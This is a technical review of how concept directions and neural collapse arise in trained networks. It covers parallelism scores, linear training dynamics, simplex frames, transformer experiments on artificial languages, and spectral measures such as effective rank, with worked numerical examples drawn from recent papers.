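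This explains how a direction could survive, but not why the embeddings have it to begin with. It suits some concepts better than others: a French word can encode "French" by itself, but no single Othello move encodes "mine" or "yours", and no single word determines whether a sentence is true. It also doesn't fit the factuality direction that nearly reverses in later layers when a model has been told to lie.

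### Frequent facts

If directions come from patterns in the training data, they should be clearer for patterns that appear there more often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), using 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. It is the only study that Lee and colleagues list as an empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

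They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two OLMo models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion. For OLMo, they could reconstruct the training batches and count how often the two halves of a fact had appeared in the same sequence by each of eight checkpoints. For GPT-J, they had counts only for the whole corpus.

For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's representation in a middle layer ("Miles Davis") to the last-layer representation that produces the answer ("trumpet"). To get the map's matrix, they computed how the last-layer representation changes with small changes in the subject's representation, and averaged the result over eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's representation, for instance to make the model answer "guitar", and recorded the share of edits that worked.

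A single direction requires the step from France to Paris to equal the step from Japan to Tokyo. A linear map is less strict, because it lets the steps differ as long as they depend linearly on the country's representation.

In OLMo-7B, the success rate of the edits correlated more strongly with how often subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This suggests that larger models need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish it.

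The frequency threshold in OLMo was about the same early and late in training. Relations that were frequent enough already had good linear maps after 41 billion tokens, when the 7-billion-parameter model had seen about 2% of its training data. This is evidence against the idea that long training alone produces linear maps. It doesn't show that frequency causes them, because frequent relations may also be simpler. Training models on text that mentions each fact a chosen number of times would test this directly.

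A model can also answer correctly about facts without having a linear map for them. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples of the task, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. The opposite happened with foods and their countries at one point in training, when 65% of edits worked but only 42% of answers were correct.

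The relationship is strong enough to help estimate how often terms appear in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where it predicted how often an answer appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases. A regression that used only the model's confidence and accuracy did so in 42% of cases. Single estimates can still be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the first regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

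### Two parts in competition

Unlike these explanations, the derivation by Yang and colleagues shows exactly how the parallelism score changes during training. It covers a small linear network that learns the red and blue squares and circles. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix to get the representation, then multiplies the representation by a readout to get the output. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on the size of the readout.

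As with gender in English and French, the shape direction has a shared part g and a context-dependent part i, which here separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. With q = ‖i‖²/‖g‖², the formula for the parallelism score becomes

α = (1 − q) / (1 + q)

The inputs and targets also have ratios, q_x and q_y. If the same pixels distinguish squares from circles in both colours, q_x is 0. If the targets have one output for shape and another for colour, q_y is 0. If they are one-hot labels for the four classes, q_y is 1.

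Let a be the strength of either part in the representation. It is proportional to the part's squared length, scaled so that the readout removes half the error along that part when a = 1. Yang and colleagues show that each part grows independently of the other, according to

da/dt = r a / (1 + a)²

The rate r is proportional to the part's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate r. The remaining error along the part is 1/(1 + a) of its original size, so growth slows as the network fits the targets. When a is large, it grows only as √(2rt).

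The rates for i and g have the ratio q_x q_y. Late in training, each strength is proportional to the square root of its rate, so q approaches √(q_x q_y). The final score is therefore

α_final = (1 − √(q_x q_y)) / (1 + √(q_x q_y))

Suppose q_x is 0.4 and q_y is 0.1. The parallelism score is then 0.43 for the inputs and 0.82 for the targets. The square root of the product of q_x and q_y is 0.2, so the score for the representation ends at (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 0.67. If either q_x or q_y is 0, the final score is 1. This agrees with an earlier proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that networks with a separate output for each concept reach perfect parallelism at the optimum.

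### Rising above the final value

The score rises close to 1 before falling to 0.67. In this example, the colour-dependent part grows at only 4% of the rate of the shared part, so the shared part becomes large while the colour-dependent part has hardly changed. The shared part then slows down because little error is left along it. The colour-dependent part is still growing exponentially, and the score falls as this part catches up.

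Suppose the shared part starts with a strength of 0.01 and the colour-dependent part with 0.004, the same ratio as in the inputs. One unit of time is 1/r for the shared part. The score passes 0.9 at about time 2 and peaks at 0.995 at about time 22. By then the shared part has grown to 4.05, but the colour-dependent part is still below 0.01. The score stays above 0.9 until about time 191.

Yang and colleagues prove that smaller initial weights make the score peak higher but don't affect its final value. If the shared part in the example starts with a strength of 10, the score peaks at 0.68, barely above its final value. If it starts at 1, the score peaks at 0.81. As the initial weights approach zero, the peak approaches 1.

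Smaller initial weights also keep the score near its peak for longer. When they are ten times smaller than in the 0.01 case, the score stays above 0.9 until about time 340. In general, the time near the peak grows with the logarithm of one over the initial strength. A score near 1 at the last checkpoint could therefore mean that training stopped before the score fell.

### Deeper networks

With more layers, the final representation moves closer to the targets. For a linear network with L hidden layers whose gains stay equal during training, the final ratio at layer ℓ is

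q_ℓ = q_x^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · q_y^(ℓ/(L+1))

In the example with q_x = 0.4 and q_y = 0.1, a network with three hidden layers has final scores of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.75 from the first layer to the third. With nine hidden layers, the last layer's score reaches 0.79, and adding more layers brings it closer to the targets' score of 0.82. If the targets have a lower score than the inputs, depth lowers the score instead.

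The formula always gives a steady rise or fall from input to output, so it can't produce a peak in the middle layers, where probes for many language-model concepts work best. If the parallelism score peaks there too, the cause must be something the linear theory leaves out.

### What nonlinear steps do

In a nonlinear network, we can measure the score just before or just after the nonlinear step. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, this step can't bring a positive score closer to 1 and generally lowers it. Their proof covers the S-shaped error function and leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. Ordinary ReLU is the special case of leaky ReLU that sets negative values to zero.

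A ReLU can make the direction for shape depend on colour. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. If a neuron computes s + c before its ReLU, changing a circle to a square raises the sum by 2 in either colour. After the ReLU, the neuron outputs 2 for red squares and 0 for everything else, so it responds to shape only among red things. A second neuron that applies a ReLU to s − c responds to shape only among blue things. Changing a circle to a square therefore changes the first neuron's output for red things and the second's for blue things, so the shape direction differs between the two colours.

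A wide network contains many combinations of s and c. If the four class means form a square centred on the origin and the examples within each class don't vary, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a score of 1 before ReLU and 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, after it. A representation can therefore satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly before a nonlinear step and be far from satisfying it afterwards.

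The kind of nonlinearity also affects where training ends. With the error function, if the network operates in its nearly linear range, the final score before the nonlinear step is close to the linear theory's prediction. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Targets with q_y = 0 guarantee a final score of 1 in a linear network, but in a ReLU network with balanced shape and colour signals, they do so only if q_x is at most 1. As q_x gets very large, the score before ReLU approaches −1, meaning the shape direction for red things is the reverse of the one for blue things.

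### Tests on trained networks

Yang and colleagues trained small residual networks on computer-generated images from the 3dshapes dataset. The images showed red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying sizes, orientations and backgrounds. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

- The peak score in the last layer fell as they increased the variance of the initial weights from 0.03 to 30.
- The final score in the last layer rose as they increased the number of residual blocks from two to eight.
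- In the networks with eight blocks, the final score rose from the early layers to the later ones.

These networks are nonlinear and trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, so they differ greatly from what the theory assumes. The results support the predicted directions of the effects, but not their exact values. The targets were also artificial, with a colour-dependent part that the researchers added at a strength they chose.

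To test the effect of nonlinear steps, researchers modified two existing models. One was DINOv3, an open image model with 24 blocks. In one block at a time, they replaced the nonlinear function with one that passes its input through unchanged, then measured the score for shape just after that block. The replacement raised the score or left it the same in every block. In the unmodified model, the score tended to rise from block to block.

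When the last block's nonlinear step in Gemma 4 was made linear, the average score across 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The score rose for every concept. The test used 80 word pairs per concept. Average probe accuracy on held-out word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and fell only for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The gain in accuracy is small for a test of this size. Each concept had 80 held-out words, so the French–Spanish drop is one word, and the average gain is less than one word per concept. Many of the concepts pair English with another language, so the 18 tests aren't independent. The rise in the score is more convincing because it occurred for every concept.

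A score of 0.21 is compatible with a probe that is 94% accurate. The score is the average cosine between the differences for individual word pairs, so it is affected by everything peculiar to each word. If those peculiarities are unrelated, averaging 40 pairs removes most of them, and the averages of two separate sets of 40 would have a cosine of about 0.91. A probe trained on 40 pairs benefits from the same averaging.

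DINOv3 and Gemma 4 also use a nonlinearity called GELU, which the proof doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to other nonlinearities, and these experiments are consistent with this conjecture.

### What the theory assumes

The exact solution assumes that the readout is always the best one for the current representation, but in ordinary training the readout is also being trained. Yang and colleagues simulated both cases, and the scores differed early in training and became similar later. With the ideal readout, the score peaked early, so the assumption is least reliable when the overshoot begins. The image networks give separate evidence for the overshoot, because their readouts were trained in the usual way and their scores still rose and fell.

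The theory has only two concepts, each with two equally common values, and requires the shape, colour and colour-dependent parts to be perpendicular in both inputs and targets. A language model learns a very large number of concepts, which vary in frequency and are often correlated. It minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error, and its transformer layers make it both deep and nonlinear, a combination that Yang and colleagues haven't solved.

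A researcher who designs labels can make q_y zero, but in next-token prediction the target is whichever token comes next. Yang and colleagues note that q_y may then be far from negligible. They suggest that ReLU-like functions may suit language models because the final score depends less on the targets when the inputs have a clear structure.

Developers normally apply weight decay to the lower layers as well as the readout, but the theory penalises only the readout, so its representation keeps growing for ever. We can include decay of the representation in the growth equation by subtracting δa, where δ is its strength. Each part then settles at a = √(r/δ) − 1, or shrinks to zero if r is below δ. In the example, if r is 1 for the shared part and 0.04 for the colour-dependent part, then with δ = 0.01 they settle at 9 and 1, which gives a final score of 0.8 instead of 0.67. With δ between 0.04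 and 1, the colour-dependent part disappears and the final score is 1. Weight decay can therefore prevent some or all of the fall after the peak, so the terminal law may underestimate the final score of a network trained in the usual way.

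## Can both hypotheses hold at the same layer?

Both hypotheses can hold at the same layer unless every combination of attributes has its own one-hot label and the network collapses completely. In that case, a linear probe can still recover each attribute, but no attribute is represented by a single direction.

### Four classes with one label each

When a network trained on the four coloured shapes collapses completely, the class means form a regular tetrahedron. With a suitable choice of axes, they are:

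| Class | First coordinate (shape) | Second coordinate (colour) | Third coordinate (shape × colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue square | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A probe that reads the first coordinate gets the shape right every time, and one that reads the second gets the colour right. There are seven ways to divide four classes into two groups, and a linear probe can make all seven divisions. If we drop the third coordinate, the points form a square, and a probe can no longer separate red squares and blue circles from the other two classes, though it can still make the other six divisions.

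So the tetrahedron is as good as the square for reading shape or colour. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) make this point in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, using handwritten digits. The two attributes there are whether the digit is odd or even and whether it is small or large.

The difference appears when we compare directions. Among red things, the step from circle to square is (1, 1, 1) − (−1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 2). Among blue things it is (1, −1, −1) − (−1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, −2). Their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0, so the parallelism score is 0. The same happens in a simplex frame of any size. All pairs of different class means have the same dot product a, so for any four classes

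(m₁ − m₂)·(m₃ − m₄) = a − a − a + a = 0

A shape probe trained only on red things points along (1, 0, 1). It gives 2 for red squares and −2 for red circles, but 0 for both blue classes. Once we add a little noise, it does no better than chance on blue things.

Steering fails too. Suppose the readout rows equal the class means, and we add t times the red shape vector to a blue circle, hoping to get a blue square. The scores become:

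- red square: 4t − 1
- red circle: −4t − 1
- blue square: −1
- blue circle: 3

At t = 1, "blue circle" ties with "red square". For larger t, "red square" scores highest, and the score for "blue square" stays constant. Averaging the red and blue shape vectors gives (2, 0, 0), the direction of the probe that classifies shape correctly for both colours. Adding t times this vector makes the output a square once t exceeds 1, but "red square" and "blue square" tie at 2t − 1, so the scores no longer determine the colour. In the square arrangement, adding (2, 0) to the blue circle at (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which is the blue square.

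### A combination missing from the training data

A probe might see both colours in training but not every combination of colour with other concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) require that probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly, and that probes trained on different sets give identical probabilities. For concepts with two values and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, they prove that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the difference vectors of separate concepts must be orthogonal.

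With two concepts, the permitted sets are any three of the four classes. The square arrangement meets the conditions. In the tetrahedron, a probe trained without the blue circle separates the two squares from the red circle with the widest possible margin. It takes the dot product of the representation with (2, −1, 1), which gives 2 for each square and −4 for the red circle, and its boundary is halfway between, at −1. The blue circle gets 0, so the probe misclassifies it as a square. The blue circle is equally far from all three training classes, so its position doesn't indicate its shape.

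Uselis and colleagues call the requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation, and real models meet their conditions only partly. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, and DINO, which learns from images alone. A sum of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the variance in the models' representations, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.54, and directions for different concepts about 0.1. Probes were also more accurate on unseen combinations of concepts in models that fitted the sum better. This is a correlation across models, so better models may just do better on both measures.

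The variance figure also can't rule out a simplex frame, because Uselis and colleagues first project the representations onto the probes' directions. In the tetrahedron, ideal probes for shape and colour use only the first two coordinates, where the four classes form a square.

### Labels that keep the attributes apart

The conflict comes from the labels. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, tight clusters and parallel directions can occur together. Wang and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer, squared error and weight decay on both layers. Their main result covers ReLU networks with equal class sizes, and it requires input differences relevant to the labels to be at least as strong as irrelevant ones. At every global optimum, all examples of a class map to the same point and the parallelism score is exactly 1.

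In the solution, each hidden neuron responds to one value of one attribute, so a minimal network has one neuron each for square, circle, red and blue. A red square is then represented as (1, 0, 1, 0), a red circle as (0, 1, 1, 0), a blue square as (1, 0, 0, 1) and a blue circle as (0, 1, 0, 1). Changing a circle to a square adds (1, −1, 0, 0) for both colours.

This network satisfies NC1, because no variation remains within any of the four classes. It doesn't satisfy NC2 for those classes, because some pairs of classes are further apart than others. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) similarly found, in earlier experiments, that learning several tasks at once produced parallel directions, both with labels and with reinforcement learning. These directions helped networks learn new tasks from few examples.

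We can even keep the simplex frame if it applies to individual attributes instead of their combinations. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) study images that can have several tags, using a loss that sums the cross-entropy for each correct tag. They prove that, in the unconstrained features model, the readout rows for the tags form a simplex frame. The feature vector of an image with one tag points along that tag's row, and that of an image with two tags points along the sum of both rows.

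Let r, b, s and c be the rows for the tags red, blue, square and circle. A red square points along r + s and a red circle along r + c, so the step from red circle to red square is proportional to s − c. The step from blue circle to blue square is also proportional to s − c, because b cancels. The four rows sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the four colour-shape combinations sit at the corners of a square.

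The theorem assumes that all pairs of tags are equally common, but nothing in our example is both red and blue. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Li and colleagues left out one pair of tags, and the single-tag frame and the sums both still appeared. Both also require some pictures with only one tag. When these conditions were roughly met, the angle between the two-tag means and the matching sums shrank towards zero in every architecture the researchers tried.

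### How far one-hot labels push a network

Real networks don't reach a perfect simplex frame, so it matters how much parallelism remains on the way. The linear theory from Yang and colleagues gives an estimate. For four one-hot labels, the ratio for the targets, q_y, is 1. Suppose the inputs have a parallelism score of 0.6, which makes q_x = (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.25. With L hidden layers, the last one ends with

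q = 0.25^(1/(L+1)) and α = (1 − q)/(1 + q)

The cosines in the table assume that colour and shape are equally strong.

| Hidden layers | Final parallelism score | Cosine, classes sharing an attribute | Cosine, classes sharing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Simplex frame | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Greater depth therefore brings the last layer closer to the simplex frame. Layers within one network also differ. With ten hidden layers, the score falls from 0.56 at the first to 0.36 at the fifth and 0.06 at the last, so an early layer can match the linear representation hypothesis much more closely than the last layer, which feeds the readout.

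These numbers are calculations from a linear model trained with squared error, so we should not expect a transformer to match them, but the direction of the effect is testable. Yang and colleagues' image networks became more parallel with depth, but their training targets had only a limited colour-dependent part. If the networks were trained on four one-hot labels instead, they should become less parallel with depth.

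The score also overshoots its final value here. With one hidden layer and starting strengths of 0.01 for the shared part and 0.0025 for the colour-dependent part, it peaks at about 0.97 before falling towards 0.33. A network trained on one-hot labels could therefore seem to provide strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis at one checkpoint and for neural collapse at a later one.

### Three artificial languages

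Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis looked for such a sequence in transformers. They built three artificial languages in which inputs share hidden attributes but each has one correct next token. An ID number makes each input unique, and the model predicts only the last token.

The first language is the one with colours and shapes described earlier, with eight labels. In the second, which looks more like a sentence, the ID is followed by a determiner, up to three adjectives, a subject, a verb, another determiner and more optional adjectives, and the model has to supply the object. Each subject and each verb belongs to one of ten hidden categories, and the two categories together determine which of 100 categories the object comes from. This imitates how "The cat devoured the" suggests something edible that a cat would like. A few verb categories are common and most are rare.

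The third language has a tree structure, marked with brackets. The category of the missing token depends on the nearest earlier token that "c-commands" it. In linguistics, one item c-commands another when its parent in the tree also contains the other. The relevant token's position can therefore vary between inputs.

At each checkpoint, the researchers computed the dot product of every pair of last-layer representations and correlated these values with two reference patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of hidden attributes they share. In the simplex pattern, the similarity is 1 if the inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise, with a correction for unequal class sizes in the second language.

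In all three languages, similarity to the semantic pattern rose early and later declined, while similarity to the simplex pattern grew as training went on. Some models trained on the first language correlated almost perfectly with the semantic pattern. The collapse was less complete in the other two languages. In the second, some similarity between different labels remained after 10,000 epochs. In the third, the semantic phase peaked later and its pattern was still faintly visible at the end of training.

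Width had a larger effect than depth in the second and third languages. Wider models usually matched the semantic pattern better at their peak and then moved further towards the simplex pattern, so the early semantic phase isn't caused by having too few dimensions. In the third language, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the semantic pattern to the end. This is partly unavoidable, because a simplex frame for that language's 16 labels needs 15 dimensions, so a model with 8 can't form one, although a model with 16 could.

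The simplex pattern was generally strongest in the later layers. In the first language, the early and middle layers could keep their semantic structure while the last layer collapsed. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns strongly, so we can't assign one hypothesis to the early layers and the other to the late ones.

The correlations can mislead because inputs with the same label also share every attribute. In the first language, which has eight equally common labels, the two reference patterns correlate at 0.71, so a fully collapsed model would still score 0.71 on the semantic pattern. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, and the early rise and later fall remained.

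Even that check doesn't measure parallelism. A perfect correlation with the semantic pattern implies a parallelism score of 1, but adding the two patterns in equal parts gives a correlation of 0.97 with the semantic pattern and a parallelism score of only 0.5. For pairs with different labels alone, the correlation is exactly 1. The experiments show that shared attributes shape the representations early and matter less later. Measuring the parallelism score at the same checkpoints would show how close the directions came to being parallel.

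### Why shared attributes come first

Zhao and colleagues use a much simpler model, called a spherical bag of words, to explain the order. The model has a vector for each token. It adds up the vectors of the tokens in an input, ignoring their positions, and rescales the sum to length 1. A readout then gives the scores. Unlike the unconstrained features model, this one includes the input, so "red" contributes the same vector to every example that contains it.

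Suppose the readout is a fixed simplex frame W, the initial predictions are nearly uniform, and the initial representations have similar lengths and little alignment with their correct rows. For m examples per class, Zhao and colleagues prove that the first step of gradient descent changes the representations of the classes, before rescaling, approximately in proportion to

W(I + mBᵀB)

where I is the identity matrix and each entry of BᵀB counts the attributes that two classes share. The identity treats every class as unrelated to the others, and the second term pulls together classes with attributes in common. That term has a factor of m because the vector for "red" gets a push from every red example, while the vector for an ID gets a push from only one.

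For our four classes, this multiplies the shared part of the shape direction by 1 + 2m and leaves the colour-dependent part unchanged, so the ratio q for the change is 1/(1 + 2m)². With five examples per class, q is 1/121 and the parallelism score is 0.98, compared with 0.83 for the inputs. So one-hot labels produce almost parallel directions at first, even with the readout already fixed at the arrangement that neural collapse predicts.

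Later, the ID vectors become the main influence on the representations. Because every example has its own ID, training can eventually move each representation independently. On a sphere, the loss for an example is lowest when its representation points along the readout row for its class, so the representations form a simplex frame if gradient descent reaches a global optimum. In simulations, the same two phases appeared whether the readout was fixed or trained, and training it mainly delayed the transition between them.

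Without the rescaling to length 1, the model keeps its semantic structure even at convergence. One-hot labels therefore don't lead to a simplex frame in every model. The spherical version is more relevant to transformers because its rescaling stands in for their final layer normalisation, but a bag of words can't represent word order.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found a similar order in photograph classifiers, where clusters based on visible differences formed before clusters based on the assigned labels. It is less clear whether language models go through the second phase. Zhao and colleagues point out that their models were trained on the same data for up to 10,000 epochs, whereas language models normally train mostly on fresh text. They leave open what would happen with fresh text. In the bag-of-words model, an ID that appeared only once would get only one update, so IDs would probably not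 come to dominate in the same way. Short contexts that recur with different next tokens would also help keep similar contexts together.

### Which versions exclude each other?

The table compares four versions of the linear representation hypothesis with two degrees of collapse. Its entries are for exact collapse and cover only the examples that have collapsed. In the first three rows, the class label determines the concept, as the label "red square" determines the shape.

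| Version of the linear representation hypothesis | Each class at one point (NC1) | Also a simplex frame over all combinations (NC1 and NC2) |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe trained on all combinations can read the concept | Compatible | Compatible |
| The concept has the same direction in every context | Compatible | Excluded |
| Adding one vector changes the concept and nothing else | Compatible | Excluded |
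| A linear probe can read a concept that varies within a class | Excluded | Excluded |

"Compatible" means only that both can be true. NC1 alone doesn't make directions parallel, since the four points could be anywhere. The exclusions in the second and third rows come from NC2 and apply only when the classes in the frame are combinations of attributes. A frame over separate tags is compatible with parallel directions, as the tagged pictures show.

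The frame also needs enough dimensions. If the representation of the coloured shapes had only two dimensions, four evenly spaced one-hot classes would form a square. The shape score would then be 1 if the red square were opposite the blue circle, and 0 or −1 in the other two arrangements. If the network put similar classes next to each other, as the one that sorted cars, cats, dogs and trucks did, classes that share an attribute would be neighbours, and shape and colour would each have a single direction.

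A language model has too few dimensions for a simplex frame over its whole vocabulary, so the strict exclusion doesn't apply to the vocabulary as a whole. It could still apply to a small group of tokens. If the class means for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" formed a simplex frame among themselves, the vector from "king" to "queen" would be orthogonal to the vector from "man" to "woman".

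## Which measurements can tell sharpening from flattening?

No single measurement can tell sharpening from flattening. A network's variance can spread over more dimensions while its clusters stay perfectly tight, and a fully collapsed network can have the same effective rank as one that stores a lot of context. Telling such cases apart takes at least four measurements: cluster spread, the spectrum (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, from largest to smallest), the parallelism score, and how well a probe transfers to new contexts.

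### Two summaries of the spectrum

Effective rank, as before, is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is an eigenvalue's share of the total. The spectral decay exponent describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the ith largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−β), the exponent is β. Researchers estimate it by fitting a line to the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position i. The slope of that line is −β. A larger exponent means variance is more concentrated.

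| Eigenvalues | Decay exponent | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 | 1 | 3.46 |
| 144, 36, 16, 9 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 12/i, for i from 1 to 8 | 1 | 6.15 |

With four dimensions, the two summaries rank the spectra in the same order of flatness. The last row has the same exponent as the second but a much higher effective rank, because effective rank also depends on the number of dimensions. The exponent is therefore easier to compare between models of different widths. But real spectra follow a power law only roughly, so the fitted exponent depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes.

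The name "RankMe" refers to two different quantities. *RankMe* (2022) applied the entropy formula to the singular values of the representation matrix, without subtracting the mean. Li and colleagues use the same name when they apply the formula to covariance eigenvalues. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the third spectrum in the table has a RankMe of 3.46 under the original definition and 2.43 under Li and colleagues' definition. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both.

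Centring the representations can reverse a trend. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, at 15 times the normal learning rate. The singular-value version fell in all three runs with centring, but rose in two of them without it.

A third measure, stable rank, is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. A spectrum with its variance split equally between two dimensions has a stable rank of 2, and so does one with half its variance in one dimension and a sixth in each of three others. Their effective ranks are 2 and 3.46. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both measures because stable rank mostly reflects how dominant the top direction is, while effective rank also reflects the rest of the spectrum.

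### A cube and a simplex frame

Suppose the red and blue squares and circles also come in two sizes, which makes eight classes. Each class sits at a corner of a cube, with coordinates of ±1 for shape, colour and size. The covariance matrix has three eigenvalues of 1, so the effective rank is 3. Changing a circle to a square always adds (2, 0, 0), so the parallelism score is 1.

We can now add four coordinates: the products shape × colour, shape × size, colour × size and shape × colour × size. Each class then has a squared length of 7, and any two classes have a dot product of −1, so the cosine between them is −1/7. This is the simplex frame for eight classes, with seven eigenvalues of 1 and an effective rank of 7. Changing a circle to a square now changes the shape coordinate and its three products, and the parallelism score is 0, as in every simplex frame.

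Multiplying the four extra coordinates by t and increasing t from 0 to 1 moves the classes gradually from the cube to the simplex frame. The parallelism score is (1 − t²)/(1 + 3t²). At t = ½, it is 0.43 and the effective rank is 5.66. The spectrum flattens as t grows, but the clusters stay perfectly sharp because each class occupies a single point at every t.

The decay exponent does not detect this change if we compare only the endpoints. The non-zero eigenvalues are equal in both arrangements, so the exponent is 0 for each. The participation ratio, another common measure, gives the same values as effective rank, 3 and 7. Both measures equal K whenever K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes.

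However, a representation can have an effective rank of 7 without being a simplex frame. If the examples of each class in the cube also vary with a variance of 1 along each of four further directions, which store context unrelated to the attributes, there are again seven eigenvalues of 1, and the spectrum is exactly that of the simplex frame. But the parallelism score is still 1, and the class-distance normalised variance is 0.69 instead of 0. The effective rank of the class means alone also distinguishes the two cases, since it is 3 for the cube and 7 for the simplex frame.

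An effective rank of 3 also doesn't guarantee shared directions. If we swap each blue square in the original cube with the blue circle of the same size, the classes still occupy the same eight corners, so the spectrum is unchanged. But the shape direction for blue things is now the reverse of the one for red things, so a shape probe trained on red things gets every blue one wrong. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* that effective rank can't distinguish arrangements with the same spectrum.

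### Reading the measurements together

The table shows what to expect from four kinds of change, assuming that each combination of attributes is one of K classes and that there are enough dimensions for a simplex frame. Cluster spread is measured relative to the distances between classes.

| What is happening | Cluster spread | Effective rank | Parallelism score | Probe transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
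| Collapse to one-hot labels | Falls towards 0 | Approaches K − 1, from above or below | Approaches 0 | Approaches chance |
| Shared concept directions form | Need not change | For the class means, approaches the number of attributes | Rises towards 1 | Improves |
| The network stores more context | Rises | Usually rises | Need not change | Gets worse only if the context varies along the probe |
| Only the scale changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

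Real networks can combine these changes, as when separate labels for each attribute produce both tight clusters and parallel directions.

Probe transfer can't replace the parallelism score, because it can hide a loss of parallelism. In the error formula from Yang and colleagues, a wider gap between the class means can make up for a lower score. For example, if the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the gap grows from 4 to 8 standard deviations, the error stays at about 5.5%.

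The last row of the table holds only for measurements that ignore scale, such as effective rank and cosines. As *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out, a rank that counts eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff does not ignore scale. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) therefore uses effective rank and cosines together to distinguish a loss of dimensions from a change of scale.

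Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a real case with eight conditions. Llama and Qwen models played a game in which they saw a nonsense word, answered "left" or "right" and received a reward. A hidden rule determined the correct answers and sometimes reversed without warning. The eight conditions were the combinations of the rule's two versions, the two answers and two reward sizes.

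Zeng and Wang measured parallelism, probe transfer and ordinary probe accuracy for all 35 ways of dividing the conditions into two groups of four. High ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of shared directions, because a linear probe can make all 35 divisions in a simplex frame but only 7 in a cube. When they fine-tuned models on sequences from the game, parallelism rose by about 33% and probe transfer by about 13%, which is consistent with shared directions forming.

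### When a few dimensions dominate

Some language models have a few extremely large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30–40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two directions could account for 50–90% of the variance, while in the other models it took hundreds.

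These activations can make effective rank useless. In layer 14 of the original Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance, so the effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. It could hardly fall further, even if the representation lost most of its other dimensions. Rescaling every token's representation to the same length raised the effective rank to 309. At the last layer, the same correction changed it only from 193 to 192.

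*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) instead limits the five highest-variance dimensions to three standard deviations from their means and recomputes the effective rank. If a trend disappears after either correction, it probably came from the outliers. But rescaling each token's vector also removes real differences in length, so it is best to report results with and without rescaling.

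High variance doesn't mean high importance, either. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B's representations, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 22%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. Effective rank gives most weight to high-variance directions, so it could miss changes in the directions the model needs to answer correctly.

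### Comparing checkpoints

The categories have to stay fixed across checkpoints. If a researcher reclusters the tokens at every checkpoint, a change in the result may come from the new groups instead of the representations. Abrahao formed his categories once, from the final checkpoint, and used the same tokens throughout. This could favour late checkpoints, because the groups fit the final representations best, so he repeated the analysis with parts of speech, which don't depend on any checkpoint.

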